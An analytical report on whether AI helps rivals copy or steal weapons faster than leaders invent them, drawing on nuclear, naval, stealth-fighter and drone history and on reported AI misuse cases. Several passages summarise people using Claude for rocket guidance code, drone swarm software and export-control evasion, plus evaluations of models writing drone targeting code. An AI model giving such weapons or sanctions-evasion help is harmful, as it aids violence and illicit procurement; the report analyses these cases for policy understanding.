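# Does AI speed the copying and theft of weapons as much as their invention?

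## What a weapons lead is and how rivals close it

A state holds a weapons lead while its armed forces have a weapon in service that a rival cannot yet match. Rivals eventually close the lead by stealing plans, taking captured weapons apart, buying the parts, or redoing the work once they have seen that it can succeed. The first state keeps its advantage only if it has moved on to something better by then. Artificial intelligence (AI) can speed both invention and copying. Its effect on a lead depends on which it speeds more, at which stage of the work, and for which weapon.

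In this report, the *leader* is the state that fields a given weapon first, and the *follower* is a rival trying to match it. *Innovation* means developing and fielding a weapon that nobody has yet fielded. *Imitation* means matching one that already exists, by any means.

Iran's Shahed-136 shows the process on a small scale. It is a cheap drone that flies into its target and explodes, and it first appeared in 2021 (Chapple, *Return To Sender?*). Russia now builds it in large numbers as the Geran-2 (Parsch, *SpektreWorks LUCAS*, 2025). In July 2025 the Arizona company SpektreWorks showed an American copy, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS), reportedly based on a Shahed that Ukrainian forces had recovered (FlightGlobal). By 3 December a squadron of them was ready in the Middle East, according to CENTCOM, the US military command for the region (*U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack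 Drone Force in the Middle East*, 2025). American forces fired them at Iran on 28 February 2026 (DroneXL, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said publicly that the Americans had taken an Iranian design home, "made them better, and fired them right back" (quoted in Sandboxx).

Iran led in cheap attack drones, and the United States, the richest military power on earth, followed by copying its technology. Bloomberg Government's *US Deploys Cheap Attack Drone Copied From Iranian Technology* (2025) described the deployment as a tacit admission that American industry had fallen behind in cheap weapons. "Leader" describes a state's position on one weapon, so the same state can lead in stealth aircraft and follow in disposable drones.

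### From idea to trained forces

Suppose a state fields a drone whose guidance keeps it on target when the enemy jams the radio link. The state went through several stages of work to develop and field it, and a rival has to go through most of them too, no matter what it manages to copy.

Developing a weapon starts with deciding that it is possible and worth the money. Engineers then turn that decision into drawings, parts lists and software, and testing shows where the design is wrong. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. The cell fired the rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours its members returned to ask Claude why. Larger systems have more faults to find. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy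 magazine, treats 5.9 defects per thousand lines of code as a fairly low error rate. That is 5,900 defects per million lines, and a modern fighter jet runs on several million lines.

Production needs factories, machine tools and suppliers who deliver parts of consistent quality. The stages need not come in a fixed order. Russian drones often begin with civilian engineers and volunteers in garages, go to the front in small numbers, and get state money for mass production only after they have worked in battle, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

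*Fielding* a weapon means having it in service in useful numbers with trained users, so a prototype does not count. After fielding a weapon, a military still has to work out what to use it for. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) gives the aircraft carrier as an example. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918 and at first wanted its planes mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies saw it as a mobile airfield, and they gained the advantage. The Soviet Union then tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, though nothing about the idea was secret.

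### The routes a follower can take

According to MITRE (2022), a research organisation that works for the US government, China's military acquires foreign technology in three main ways: purchase, theft, and reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it is made and how it works. Rivals can also catch up without access to the leader's property, either by redoing the work from scratch or by piecing the weapon together from what the leader has let the public see.

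A follower who redoes the work still has one large advantage, which is knowing that the weapon works. The Americans who built the first atomic bomb didn't know this. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* recounts that the wartime research chief Vannevar Bush went through three scientific committees before he asked President Roosevelt to approve a full-scale effort, and that the designers were unsure until the test of July 1945 whether their plutonium device would explode. Every later programme began with that question answered. Knowing the answer spares a follower some dead ends and a good deal of political doubt, but it doesn't provide a design.

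Public photographs, patents, tenders and company filings reveal what a weapon can do and sometimes who makes its parts. Anthropic describes a China-based team of three that studied a truck-mounted microwave weapon for stopping drone swarms, days after its existence became public. The team used Claude and open and commercial databases to try to identify the device that generates the microwaves and its supplier, aiming to reverse-engineer the weapon and find countermeasures. In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory in California tested how far public material could take newcomers in the hardest case, nuclear weapons. In what Nautilus describes as the top-secret "Nth Country Experiment", it asked three young physicists who knew nothing of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources alone, and they produced a design. They did not have to make fuel, machine parts or set off a device,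 so the experiment tested only the design stage.

Theft goes further, because the thief gets the working documents. Hackers whom Anthropic links to Russian state espionage stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. They spent several days on it and learned the product's architecture, its parts list, which suppliers it depended on, and details of a product the maker had not announced. That would give a follower who wants a better guided drone a large share of the design work in under a week.

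A country that steals weapon plans still has to build the industry to use them. The Soviet Union had documents on the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but by Dennis's account it still had to build a whole nuclear industry, which took four years, slightly longer than the American project. Plans also lack *tacit knowledge*, the skill that experienced people hold and no document records. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, whom Physics Today quotes, contrast it with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy. Dennis notes that when the United States opened Livermore as a second weapons laboratory in 1952, its designers had every document from the first, at Los Alamos, yet their first two tests fizzled. Some of the failure came from ambition, since Livermore's people wanted weapons completely different from the Los Alamos ones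 and used new materials. Dennis concludes that missing skill seldom stops a programme but makes early failures more frequent and the whole effort slower and more expensive.

Tacit knowledge can also be written down or built into machines over time. Dennis recalls that the standard method for copying DNA once worked only in laboratories with one technician who had "golden hands". Now laboratories buy a machine that does it. If AI can write down or automate more of what weapons engineers know by feel, theft would help rivals more than it did in Fuchs's day.

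Unlike plans, a captured weapon can be measured, weighed, run and cut open. Engineers can see which compromises its maker chose, but not the order of manufacture, the reasons for each tolerance, the readable source code, or what the maker tried and dropped. These gaps mattered little with the Shahed. LUCAS, the American drone modeled on it, went from concept to development in 18 months and costs an estimated $35,000 to $40,000 apiece, according to SOAA's *The Rise of America's LUCAS Drone*. A stealth fighter would probably be harder to copy. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue that growing complexity has made the most advanced weapons harder to imitate.

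A follower can buy parts it cannot make. In another of Anthropic's cases, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong who could pass on European-made goods, including German magnetic sensors, despite export controls. Such a buyer still cannot make the part and depends on a supply channel that others can close. Hiring people is the surest way to move tacit knowledge. In the 1930s, physicists who wanted a cyclotron, the first practical atom-smasher, often could not get one to work from published papers, and Merle Tuve, a leading experimenter in Washington, hired a graduate of the Berkeley group that had invented it. But there may be few people to hire. Dennis reports that the United States had only about 50 fully fledged bomb designers at the height of the Cold War, and that each took roughly ten years to train. A follower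 that hired a designer would still need someone else to do the machining.

### Lag, capability gap and relative lag

The *lag* is the time between when the leader fields a capability and when the follower does. For the Shahed it was about four years, if 2021 counts as the year Iran fielded it. The engineering took much less time. If SOAA's 18 months ended with the July 2025 unveiling, the Americans began around the start of 2024, after more than half of the lag had passed. A lag includes any time before the follower wants the weapon, and design tools don't shorten that part.

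The *capability gap* is how much better the leader's weapons are than the follower's at one moment. The *relative lag* is the lag divided by the time the leader takes to produce its next generation:

relative lag = lag ÷ time between the leader's generations

If both sides keep a steady pace, this ratio is also the average number of generations by which the follower trails. Suppose a follower copies each new drone two years after the leader introduces it. If the leader introduces one every ten years, both sides have the same drone for eight years out of ten. If the leader introduces one every two years, the follower is always a generation behind, because each copy arrives just as the leader replaces the original.

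| Lag | New generation every | Relative lag | Follower is a generation behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 10 years | 0.4 | 4 years in 10 |
| 2 years | 10 years | 0.2 | 2 years in 10 |
| 2 years | 2 years | 1.0 | all the time |

From the top row to the bottom one, the follower's lag halves, but the follower goes from being behind four years in ten to being behind all the time. The capability gap also depends on how much each generation improves the weapon. Suppose each ten-year generation doubles the drone's range, while each two-year generation adds a tenth. When the follower is behind in the top row, it has half the leader's range. In the bottom row it always has about nine per cent less, which might hardly show in battle. So knowing that AI halves the time it takes to copy a weapon is not enough to establish whether the lead has shrunk.

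GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in 2026 that major American weapons programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and that the Pentagon's faster track aims for five. If these are treated as generation times, a two-year lag is about 0.17 of a generation on the slow track and 0.4 on the fast one. This comparison is rough, because programmes overlap and a leader can improve a weapon between generations, most easily by changing its software. Horowitz's general rule is that the first country to adopt a technology keeps its edge when the technology spreads slowly and loses it when the technology spreads fast. That speed also needs to be measured against how long the leader takes to make its next advance.

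### Copying the weapon and copying the AI

A follower can copy a drone, or it can copy the AI that helped the leader's engineers design it. The two are easy to confuse when the drone carries AI. Onboard software that picks out a vehicle on a road is part of the weapon. The AI that wrote and tested this software is not on the drone, and whoever has it can use it on the next weapon too.

An AI model is a program whose abilities are stored in its parameters, a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted. An *AI agent* is a model that uses tools to work towards a goal with little human help. It takes a step, such as writing code or searching files, then looks at the result and decides what to do next. The Yemeni cell ran several agents at once. One wrote the code, another did research, and a third reviewed the code.

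Most of the strongest models run only on their developers' computers, so the developer can watch for misuse and ban a user, as Anthropic did with this cell. An *open-weight model* has trained parameters that anyone can download and run, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. Such models help a follower considerably, though less than the strongest models do. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), AI models wrote guidance software for a simulated drone. Software from Anthropic's Opus 5 hit the target in 20 per cent of 540 simulated launches, and software from Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in 1.6 per cent.

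Followers can also take abilities from a closed model through *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in which military-linked researchers did this with American models. One Chinese army unit could not let an outside model handle classified material, so it had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside military networks. The unit gained a tool for its own work but did not copy a weapon.

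Scholars disagree about how much AI helps a country that is behind. Horowitz argues that software spreads more easily than hardware and that commercial technology spreads faster than purely military technology, so AI with civilian roots could narrow the gap between armed forces. He expects the opposite if the useful military versions need secret research or very expensive computing. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, doubt that even civilian technology would narrow the gap. They compare AI to electricity, whose military effects took decades and favoured countries with a strong electrical industry. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its weak industry kept it from making full use of electricity. Its output of electricity per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. The comparison holds only if AI also needs a broad base of engineers and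 factories before it brings military benefits. It would be weaker if AI could do some of the engineers' work.

### The judgements to make

Working out how AI affects a particular weapons lead requires answering several questions, and the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. How long did followers take before AI, and was copying getting easier or harder?
2. How much time does AI take off the invention of a new weapon?
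3. How much more can thieves steal with AI, and how much more can they do with it?
4. How far does AI shorten copying from captured hardware, code and public traces?
5. Does the follower have AI as good as the leader's?
6. How much of the road from a copied design to a fielded force does AI leave as long as before?
7. What do these changes, taken together, do to the lag, the capability gap and the relative lag?
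8. If copying does get faster, do more equal rivals behave more calmly?
9. Or does a leader who sees its lead running out attack while it still has one?

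## How long copying took before AI, and why it was getting harder

Before AI, the most complex weapons had been taking longer to copy. Before the First World War, Germany matched Britain's newest type of battleship in three to five years. A century later, China took twelve years to produce a rival to America's newest stealth fighter, and its aircraft was still worse even though it had stolen American designs. Delays like these are the baseline for judging how AI affects copying.

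### Six cases

The table's dates for ships and aircraft come from Gilli and Gilli, and its dates for the atomic bomb come from a chronology by MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

| Weapon and leader | Follower | Main route | Lag | What held the follower up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship, Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909–11 | Its own industry, with some British equipment | 3–5 years | A navy that had ignored the idea and neglected turbines |
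| Atomic bomb, United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | Stolen description of the American bomb | 4 years | Building a nuclear industry, and production engineering |
| Atomic bomb, United States, 1945 | Britain, 1952 | Scientists who had worked on the American bomb | 7 years | A start only in 1947, and too few skilled staff |
| Atomic bomb, United States, 1945 | China, 1964 | Its own design, with Soviet training and equipment | 19 years | A start only around 1955, and the loss of Soviet help in 1960 |
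| F-22 stealth fighter, United States, 2005 | China (J-20), 2017 | Hacking, a crashed American aircraft, foreign parts and advisers | 12 years, without equalling it | Engines, software and the shape of the airframe |
| Engine for such a fighter, United States, 2005 | China, not by early 2019 | Buying and studying foreign engines, and its own research | Over 13 years | Faults whose cause its engineers could not find |

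The nuclear rows measure the time from the inventor's first test to the copier's first test, and a stock of usable bombs came later. Each lag also includes the time before the copying country started its programme. Britain started in 1947 and took five years, while China took about nine years from its start. The American programme took three years, from 1942 to 1945, and MacKenzie finds that every later programme seems to have taken longer.

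Stealth fighters show much the same pattern. The F-22 went into service about twenty years after the project started, and the J-20 about twenty years after China began work in the late 1990s. In these cases, the follower knew that the weapon worked and had seen or stolen a good deal of information about it, but still took at least as long as the inventor to put it into service.

A lag also depends on what the follower has to match. America's first stealth fighter, the F-117, entered service in 1987, and China fielded its own, the J-20, 30 years later. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, their reply in The Diplomat to a critic, Gilli and Gilli grant that the J-20 may equal or beat the F-117 in some respects, such as manoeuvrability. Measured from the F-22, which entered service 18 years after the F-117, China's lag was 12 years, but only if the J-20 counts as a match for the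 F-22.

### Why the plans were not enough

Klaus Fuchs had helped to design the American plutonium bomb, and his documents included a detailed diagram of it, yet they saved little time. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) attribute this to tacit knowledge. If written knowledge were enough, they reason, any country with the nuclear material and good plans would find the bomb easy to make. If the work also takes tacit knowledge, a country that cannot learn from the original team has to develop the same skill again, which may not be faster the second time. Its copy may also differ from the original, because it fills the gaps in the plans in its own way.

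The American project had already shown that building a bomb took much more than physics. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, in 1942, had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once somebody had made the plutonium. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi in The Independent, many of the extra people did engineering that the physicists had underestimated.

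By the 1980s American designers had some of the fastest computers in the world, but they still relied on judgement. They told the two sociologists that a prediction within 25 per cent of a test's measured yield counted as pretty good. One designer had tried and failed to put everything that designers know into a classified textbook. The designers had a motive for stressing skill, because a treaty banning tests was under debate and the importance of skill was an argument for continuing to test. But the minority in the laboratories who favoured a ban did not dispute that skill mattered so much.

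Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet atomic bomb, asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. He said Klaus Fuchs's information did little to reduce the experimental work, because Soviet scientists "had to do all the same calculations and experiments". The information did give them the confidence to pursue fewer designs in parallel than the Americans had. Most of the trouble came in production engineering, and in 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer to run it.

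Britain had something better than stolen plans, because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They helped to write a manual that they hoped would let Britain duplicate the bomb without repeating the American work. In 1944 British planners had imagined a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for all of atomic energy. By the start of 1952 the programme employed over 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them worked on the weapon. The British never managed an exact copy and changed the design twice. Pakistan, which according to American officials received a proven design from China, also took several years to master it.

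France offers a rough comparison for judging how much time the Soviet Union gained from Fuchs, because MacKenzie found no sign that France tried to copy anyone's bomb. France took five years, as long as Britain with its manual and one year longer than the Soviet Union with its stolen diagram. A saving of about a year would fit those times, but so would a larger or smaller one, because France started a decade after the Soviet Union, when more was public, and Stalin gave the Soviet project a priority that no French government could match. The times also include what each country spent making nuclear material, so MacKenzie declines to infer from them how long a design takes.

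The first Soviet, British, French and Chinese tests all seem to have worked, which MacKenzie concedes is evidence against the strongest version of the argument from tacit knowledge. Three of the four countries then moved from a first atomic test to a first hydrogen bomb test faster than the United States, which took seven years. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three, while France took eight. MacKenzie suggests that the hydrogen stage depends less on tacit skill. The followers' experience with atomic bombs may also have helped. A country can therefore lag less on its second weapon of some kind than on its first.

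### What spying was worth to East Germany

There have been too few bomb programmes to separate how much theft helped from the other differences between the countries. There is a far larger sample from East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, kept a database of the scientific and technical material that informants sent home from the West. The database survived the regime's collapse by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses it to estimate the spying's effect on the East German economy.

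The database lists 189,725 pieces of information, each with a date, a source and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson assigned the most common keywords to 16 industries. For each industry in each half of Germany they then calculated total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Their question was whether the East German industries that had received more stolen information, relative to their size, caught up faster afterwards. In simplified form, they estimated:

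change in the West–East gap over the next three years = ρ × (items received in the last three years ÷ output) + other influences

The other influences include the initial gap, patent applications on both sides, and anything specific to an industry or a year. ρ was negative, as it should be if spying helped. The gap narrowed by 6.9 percentage points more in an industry that received one standard deviation more information (about 1.4 items per million euros of output).

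The Stasi may have sent its spies wherever the planners already expected progress, so Glitz and Meyersson repeated the estimate using only the variation that came from informants already in place in 1970. They also used the drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting, for instance because they retired or lost their jobs. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects. Across 18 other developed countries, which had no access to the stolen material, they found no significant link between the information the Stasi obtained and the gap with West Germany.

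The published version, Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), concludes that without spying the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The draft had put the reduction at about 6 per cent, and because the estimate more than doubled before publication, it is best read as rough. The draft puts East German industrial productivity at about 35 per cent of the Western level in 1989, so on the published estimate spying would account for roughly five of those 35 points. On either estimate, one of the most successful spy services in history closed only a small part of the productivity gap with West Germany.

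Most of the stolen information was also of little use. Stasi evaluators rated just 2.8 per cent of assessed items "very valuable". In the draft, these had by far the largest effect, while the items rated average, two-thirds of the total, had no detectable effect. Stolen information helped most where East Germany was already close to the West. An item had about six times as much effect in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap as in the quarter with the second-largest gap. In the quarter with the largest gap, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

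Stolen information also displaced East Germany's own research. East German industries that received more of it went on to apply for fewer patents, while West German patenting did not change. The Stasi estimated that spying had saved the economy about 75 million East German marks in research. In November 1986, the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. A sample came in June 1988 and the technology behind it in September, 22 months after the request, and the Stasi recorded the order as partly fulfilled. Electronics received far more stolen information than any other industry, yet West German productivity in electronics rose from 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. By the draft's estimate, it would have reached 6.6 times without the spying.

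Glitz and Meyersson call the programme a success. The historian Kristie Macrakis, who spent years studying the Stasi files, had judged it ultimately a failure because secrecy and stealing held back East Germany's own science. But she welcomed the new study and said, in remarks quoted by Georgia Tech, that it "basically quantified" her own findings. The two judgements are compatible if the theft is considered separately from the competence it was meant to produce. The spies obtained technology, and industry kept up better than it otherwise would have, but the country still could not keep pace in the field it cared about most. Meyersson, quoted by the trade site OODA Loop, describes espionage as "a way to keep up" and not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

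None of this evidence measures weapons directly. The 16 industries do not include military and aerospace goods, and East Germany was a planned economy under a trade embargo. A country that can buy Western technology openly has less need to steal it, but may be better able to use what it steals.

### Why complexity protects the leader

Gilli and Gilli think that theft now saves a weapons maker less than it did a century ago, partly because weapons have many more parts. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands by the 1950s, and about 300,000 by the 2010s. Any two parts may be incompatible, and *n* parts form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 500 parts form about 125,000 pairs and 300,000 parts form about 45 billion. In most pairs the two parts never affect each other, but somebody has to find the pairs in which they do. Software grew even faster, from 1,000 lines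 of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the later F-35.

Small errors also matter more. Three screws that protrude less than an eighth of an inch from a stealth aircraft's skin can make it visible to radar. An error of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a rotating part can stop a jet engine from working properly. A copy that is 99 per cent correct may therefore perform much worse than the original.

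A follower, then, needs an industry almost as good as the leader's, and of the right kind, to use what it steals. This was easier when weapons and consumer goods came out of similar workshops. In the First World War, the car maker Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable and powerful aircraft engine within a year of starting work on aircraft engines. By the late Cold War it had become much harder. The Soviet Union learned from the spy ring of the American John Walker how the US Navy made the propellers that kept its submarines quiet, but no Soviet milling machine was accurate enough to make them.

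The last step in the argument is that the know-how is now spread across many people. One person could once take a design abroad in his head. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a defector from the F-35 project could bring only a fraction of the knowledge behind it. Even the best designers no longer understand the whole aircraft. Kelly Johnson, who played a leading part in developing some of America's most advanced aircraft, believed that the F-117 would never fly. It flew because of control software that dozens of other people had spent more than twenty years developing.

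The leader can lose knowledge held this way too. In the 1990s and again in 2005, the United States failed to remake Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear warheads, because few records existed and nearly all the staff who had made it were gone. Success took ten years and more than $90 million. In 2017 the US Air Force studied restarting production of the F-22, which had stopped only six years earlier, and put the cost at $10 billion, a quarter of what it had paid for 194 aircraft. MacKenzie and Spinardi had argued that nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented" if nobody trained new designers, and Fogbank is a small example of this. A thief with some of the blueprints should expect even more trouble than an owner with all of them.

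Gilli and Gilli concluded that computers do not weaken the argument, because simulation had failed to predict a serious problem with the F/A-18 fighter and gave little help in solving it. In 2019 they expected that AI would also complement engineers' intuition without replacing it.

### Dreadnoughts and stealth fighters

To test the argument, they compared Germany's effort to match HMS *Dreadnought* with China's effort to match the F-22. *Dreadnought*, which the Royal Navy commissioned in 1906, had the firepower of two or three older battleships and made every existing fleet obsolete, much as the F-22 outclassed every other fighter a century later. By the usual reasoning, China should have found it easier to catch up. Germany's economy grew by 88 per cent between 1890 and 1916, while China's grew by about 3,100 per cent between 1991 and 2017. Germany also had to pay for a large army, and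 its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, held back better ships because their cost threatened his support at home. German shipyards knew of the all-big-gun idea from 1903 but kept to obsolete designs until late 1905.

China had several kinds of outside help. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, its hackers accessed about fifty terabytes of Pentagon data, including designs for American stealth fighters. It also obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, and Russian experts taught its workers to assemble the Su-27, a modern fighter.

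Germany caught up anyway. By 1910–11 even German companies without foreign partners were making modern turbines, some of them better than the British ones. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 per cent of German shells hit, against 2.45 per cent of British ones. China had done less well with its J-20 fighter by early 2019, when Gilli and Gilli wrote. Some of the plane's features made it easier to detect, its flight software had problems, and it lacked the engines its designers had intended for it. China had spent about $22 billion on developing its own fighter engine between 2010 and 2015, but three of the four J-20s on display at the Zhuhai air show in November 2018 flew with Russian engines.

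Imitation had not made the J-20 cheap either. Gilli and Gilli cite an estimated cost of $100 million to $120 million, against $143 million for an F-22. They describe this as a saving of 14 to 20 per cent, but their own figures work out to 16 to 30 per cent. The saving is real, though part of it came from the J-20 being a worse aircraft.

The Su-27 shows even more plainly that having a weapon's technology is not the same as mastering it. In 2004 China broke off its licence agreement with Russia to build its own version of the aircraft. At one point the Chinese version's engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours of flight, while the Russian ones ran for 400. In 2016 China bought 24 heavily upgraded descendants of the same Russian aircraft. When Iran displayed its copy of a captured American stealth drone, the RQ-170, there was no evidence that it had copied more than the frame, according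 to *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018). The model on display had no landing gear.

### How well the thesis holds up

Critics objected in different ways that two cases are too few to establish a general law. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), Robert Farley argued that *Dreadnought* and stealth were different kinds of invention. *Dreadnought* combined existing technologies in a new way, an idea the United States and Japan had reached before Britain, while stealth needed new research. Farley thought precision-guided munitions were a fairer modern comparison because they also recombine existing technology, and China seemed to have mastered them better than stealth.

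The choice of weapons does explain part of the contrast between three years and twelve. Germany also began closer to the frontier than the comparison implies, because its Krupp works already made better armour than the British. But Gilli and Gilli also compare two Japanese cases, which avoids some of these problems because the country is the same. In 1905 Japan's navy relied mostly on British-built warships, and by 1912–13 it had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than Britain's own. In the 1980s and 1990s Japan was a world leader in high technology, yet the F-2 fighter it developed with American help was no better than the American F-16C it was based on and cost at least twice as much. Japan surely wanted the battleships more than the fighter, but the comparison still points the same way as the German and Chinese one.

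Farley also pointed out that China was ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. Gilli and Gilli answered that being second is of little use when a small defect lets the enemy detect the aircraft first. They added that stealth had spread remarkably slowly, even though a Soviet physicist had published the theory of reducing radar reflections in 1962. The slow spread supports their argument, but it may also mean that few countries wanted to pay for stealth.

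Michael Horowitz had taken the opposite view. He had written that copying a specific technology is not the hard part of catching up, and that closer ties with commercial industry could make military technology "lootable". In *Correspondence*, Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated the thesis with Gilli and Gilli in the journal that had published it. Gilli and Gilli had already replied to Horowitz's earlier view in their original article. They argued that if copying were easy, states would save their money and wait for others to innovate, and that even in consumer electronics, where designs ought to spread fastest, Google and Microsoft had struggled to match Apple's phones and tablets. The first point is weaker than it looks, since a state may pay for innovation just to have a few years' lead. Horowitz's worry also fits some weapons much better than others. The Americans developed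 their copy of the Shahed drone in about 18 months, and Gilli and Gilli themselves class missiles as comparatively cheap and unsophisticated, whereas their thesis is about fighters, submarines and similar machines.

China's record since 2019 does not undermine the historical half of the thesis. Even if China had put a full equal of the F-22 into service by the end of 2026, the lag would be 21 years, at least four times Germany's. So nothing it fielded in 2025 or 2026 could show that a modern fighter is as quick to copy as a dreadnought was.

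The forecast is much less reliable. Gilli and Gilli expected that China would not erode American superiority "any time soon", but they based this on an industry that was still learning. The East German figures suggest that stolen information becomes more valuable as the thief gets closer to the frontier, and the hydrogen bomb dates suggest that a country's second programme can go faster than its first. China also has advantages that the Soviet Union lacked. The Diplomat's *Why China’s Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* notes that Chinese firms are part of the supply chains of technology producers all over the world, and that Chinese students and universities take part in global research. China can therefore learn openly much of what the Soviet Union had to steal.

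If Chinese fighters now fly on reliable Chinese engines, or Chinese designers are fielding aircraft that have no foreign model, then the engineers who spent twenty years on the J-20 have acquired the skill that the stolen files left out. Another aircraft that resembles an American one would not show this. If the engineers do have that skill, their next lag should be shorter than twelve years even without AI, and comparing it with the old baseline would wrongly attribute the effect of practice to AI.

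## How much AI shortens the invention of new weapons

Most of the time savings that engineers have reported from AI are on single tasks, and the best documented are in paperwork. A new weapon also has to pass physical tests and be certified, and there is little evidence that AI speeds up either step. AI therefore probably shortens the invention of a complex weapon by much less than these reports suggest.

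The evidence also varies in quality. A saving counts here as *measured* if someone published a comparison of the work with and without AI. It is *developer-reported* if the organisation that built or uses the tool states a gain that outsiders cannot check. A saving that is only a goal or forecast is *asserted*.

### Concept search and simulation

Concept search means deciding what to try. For the drone that resists jamming, it might include looking for a lighter battery material. AI can propose candidates and predict how they will behave before anyone makes them. MatBrain, a system from an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shenzhen, does this by pairing a model that reasons about materials with one that runs databases and calculation programs. According to Xinhua's *Chinese researchers unveil lightweight dual-model AI agent for materials research* (2026), it improved prediction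 accuracy by 66 per cent over large models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. This measured gain in accuracy doesn't show how much sooner a laboratory gets a material it can use.

Better predictions save time when they spare researchers failed experiments. In Xinhua's *As AI moves deeper into scientific research, experts weigh its promise, limits* (2026), Zhao Teng, who leads the development of a materials simulator in Chongqing, says that large-scale simulation helps researchers more quickly find directions worth testing. The claim comes from a developer and includes no figure, and researchers still have to run the experiments.

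AI has more trouble with designs made of many parts. In September 2025 the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a university centre that works for the US defence department, held a workshop with the US Army on AI in engineering. Jitesh Panchal of Purdue University reported there that language models produced more varied designs when they received organised knowledge from patents, but still had difficulty making the subsystems compatible. Finding incompatible parts is a large part of why complex weapons take so long to develop.

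Engineers then test a design in computer simulations. Renee Pasman, the chief information officer of Lockheed Martin Aeronautics, says that AI is "reducing configuration study time significantly" in airflow simulations, partly by updating the calculation grid automatically. This is the company's own claim, again without a figure. In Aerospace America's *Lockheed Martin Aeronautics CIO resists AI hype*, Pasman also says that it takes judgement to tell whether a faster simulation is a better one. The US Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, has a project named Ender's Foundry to speed up simulation with AI, but so far the speed-up is only a goal.

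### Control software

Anthropic's simulated drone tests showed that AI can write control software, but no model's code could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evading or surrounded by decoys. The tests did not compare the models' speed with that of human engineers.

Some users have gone beyond simulation. Anthropic says a small team of Russian freelancers began work on an attack drone swarm in mid-May 2026. They used Claude to write and test the software, and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report any flights. Its report covers activity up to August, so the work took a little over three months at most. That is fast for a small team, but nobody knows how long the same people would have taken without AI.

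Writing code quickly with AI can also cause delays later. A speaker from Valkyrie Enterprises warned at the SERC workshop that language models blur the boundaries between parts of a program and lose the links between code and requirements. Engineers on a military project need those links to show that the software does what it should. If they have to rebuild the links by hand, they lose some of the time they saved.

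### Documentation and review

*Accelerating Systems Engineering with Generative AI* (Bradshaw, 2025), a Lockheed Martin paper, describes a six-week effort in which a team built four prototypes, including tools that generate requirements, code and tests. It reports that the work cost 67 per cent less than with traditional methods and took 70 per cent less time from start to finish.

The team tried the tools on 1LMX, Lockheed's programme for modernising its own digital systems, rather than on a weapon. The code was in ABAP, a language for business software. According to SERC's summary, the company measured the savings and showed them to be real. Bradshaw's slides say more cautiously that the effort "suggested a strong potential ROI" (return on investment). The figures are best treated as developer-reported.

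In Bradshaw's plan for the third quarter of 2025, the AI tools were already drafting test cases, but running the tests and managing the defects were only possible future uses. People still had to approve the requirements.

The best figure for review comes from Zak Ouzzif of Worcester Polytechnic Institute, whose AI framework looks for unfinished testing and documentation in aerospace projects. The framework cut review time by 45 per cent when Ouzzif tried it on real aerospace documents. This is closer to a measurement than Lockheed's figure, though it still comes from the tool's developer.

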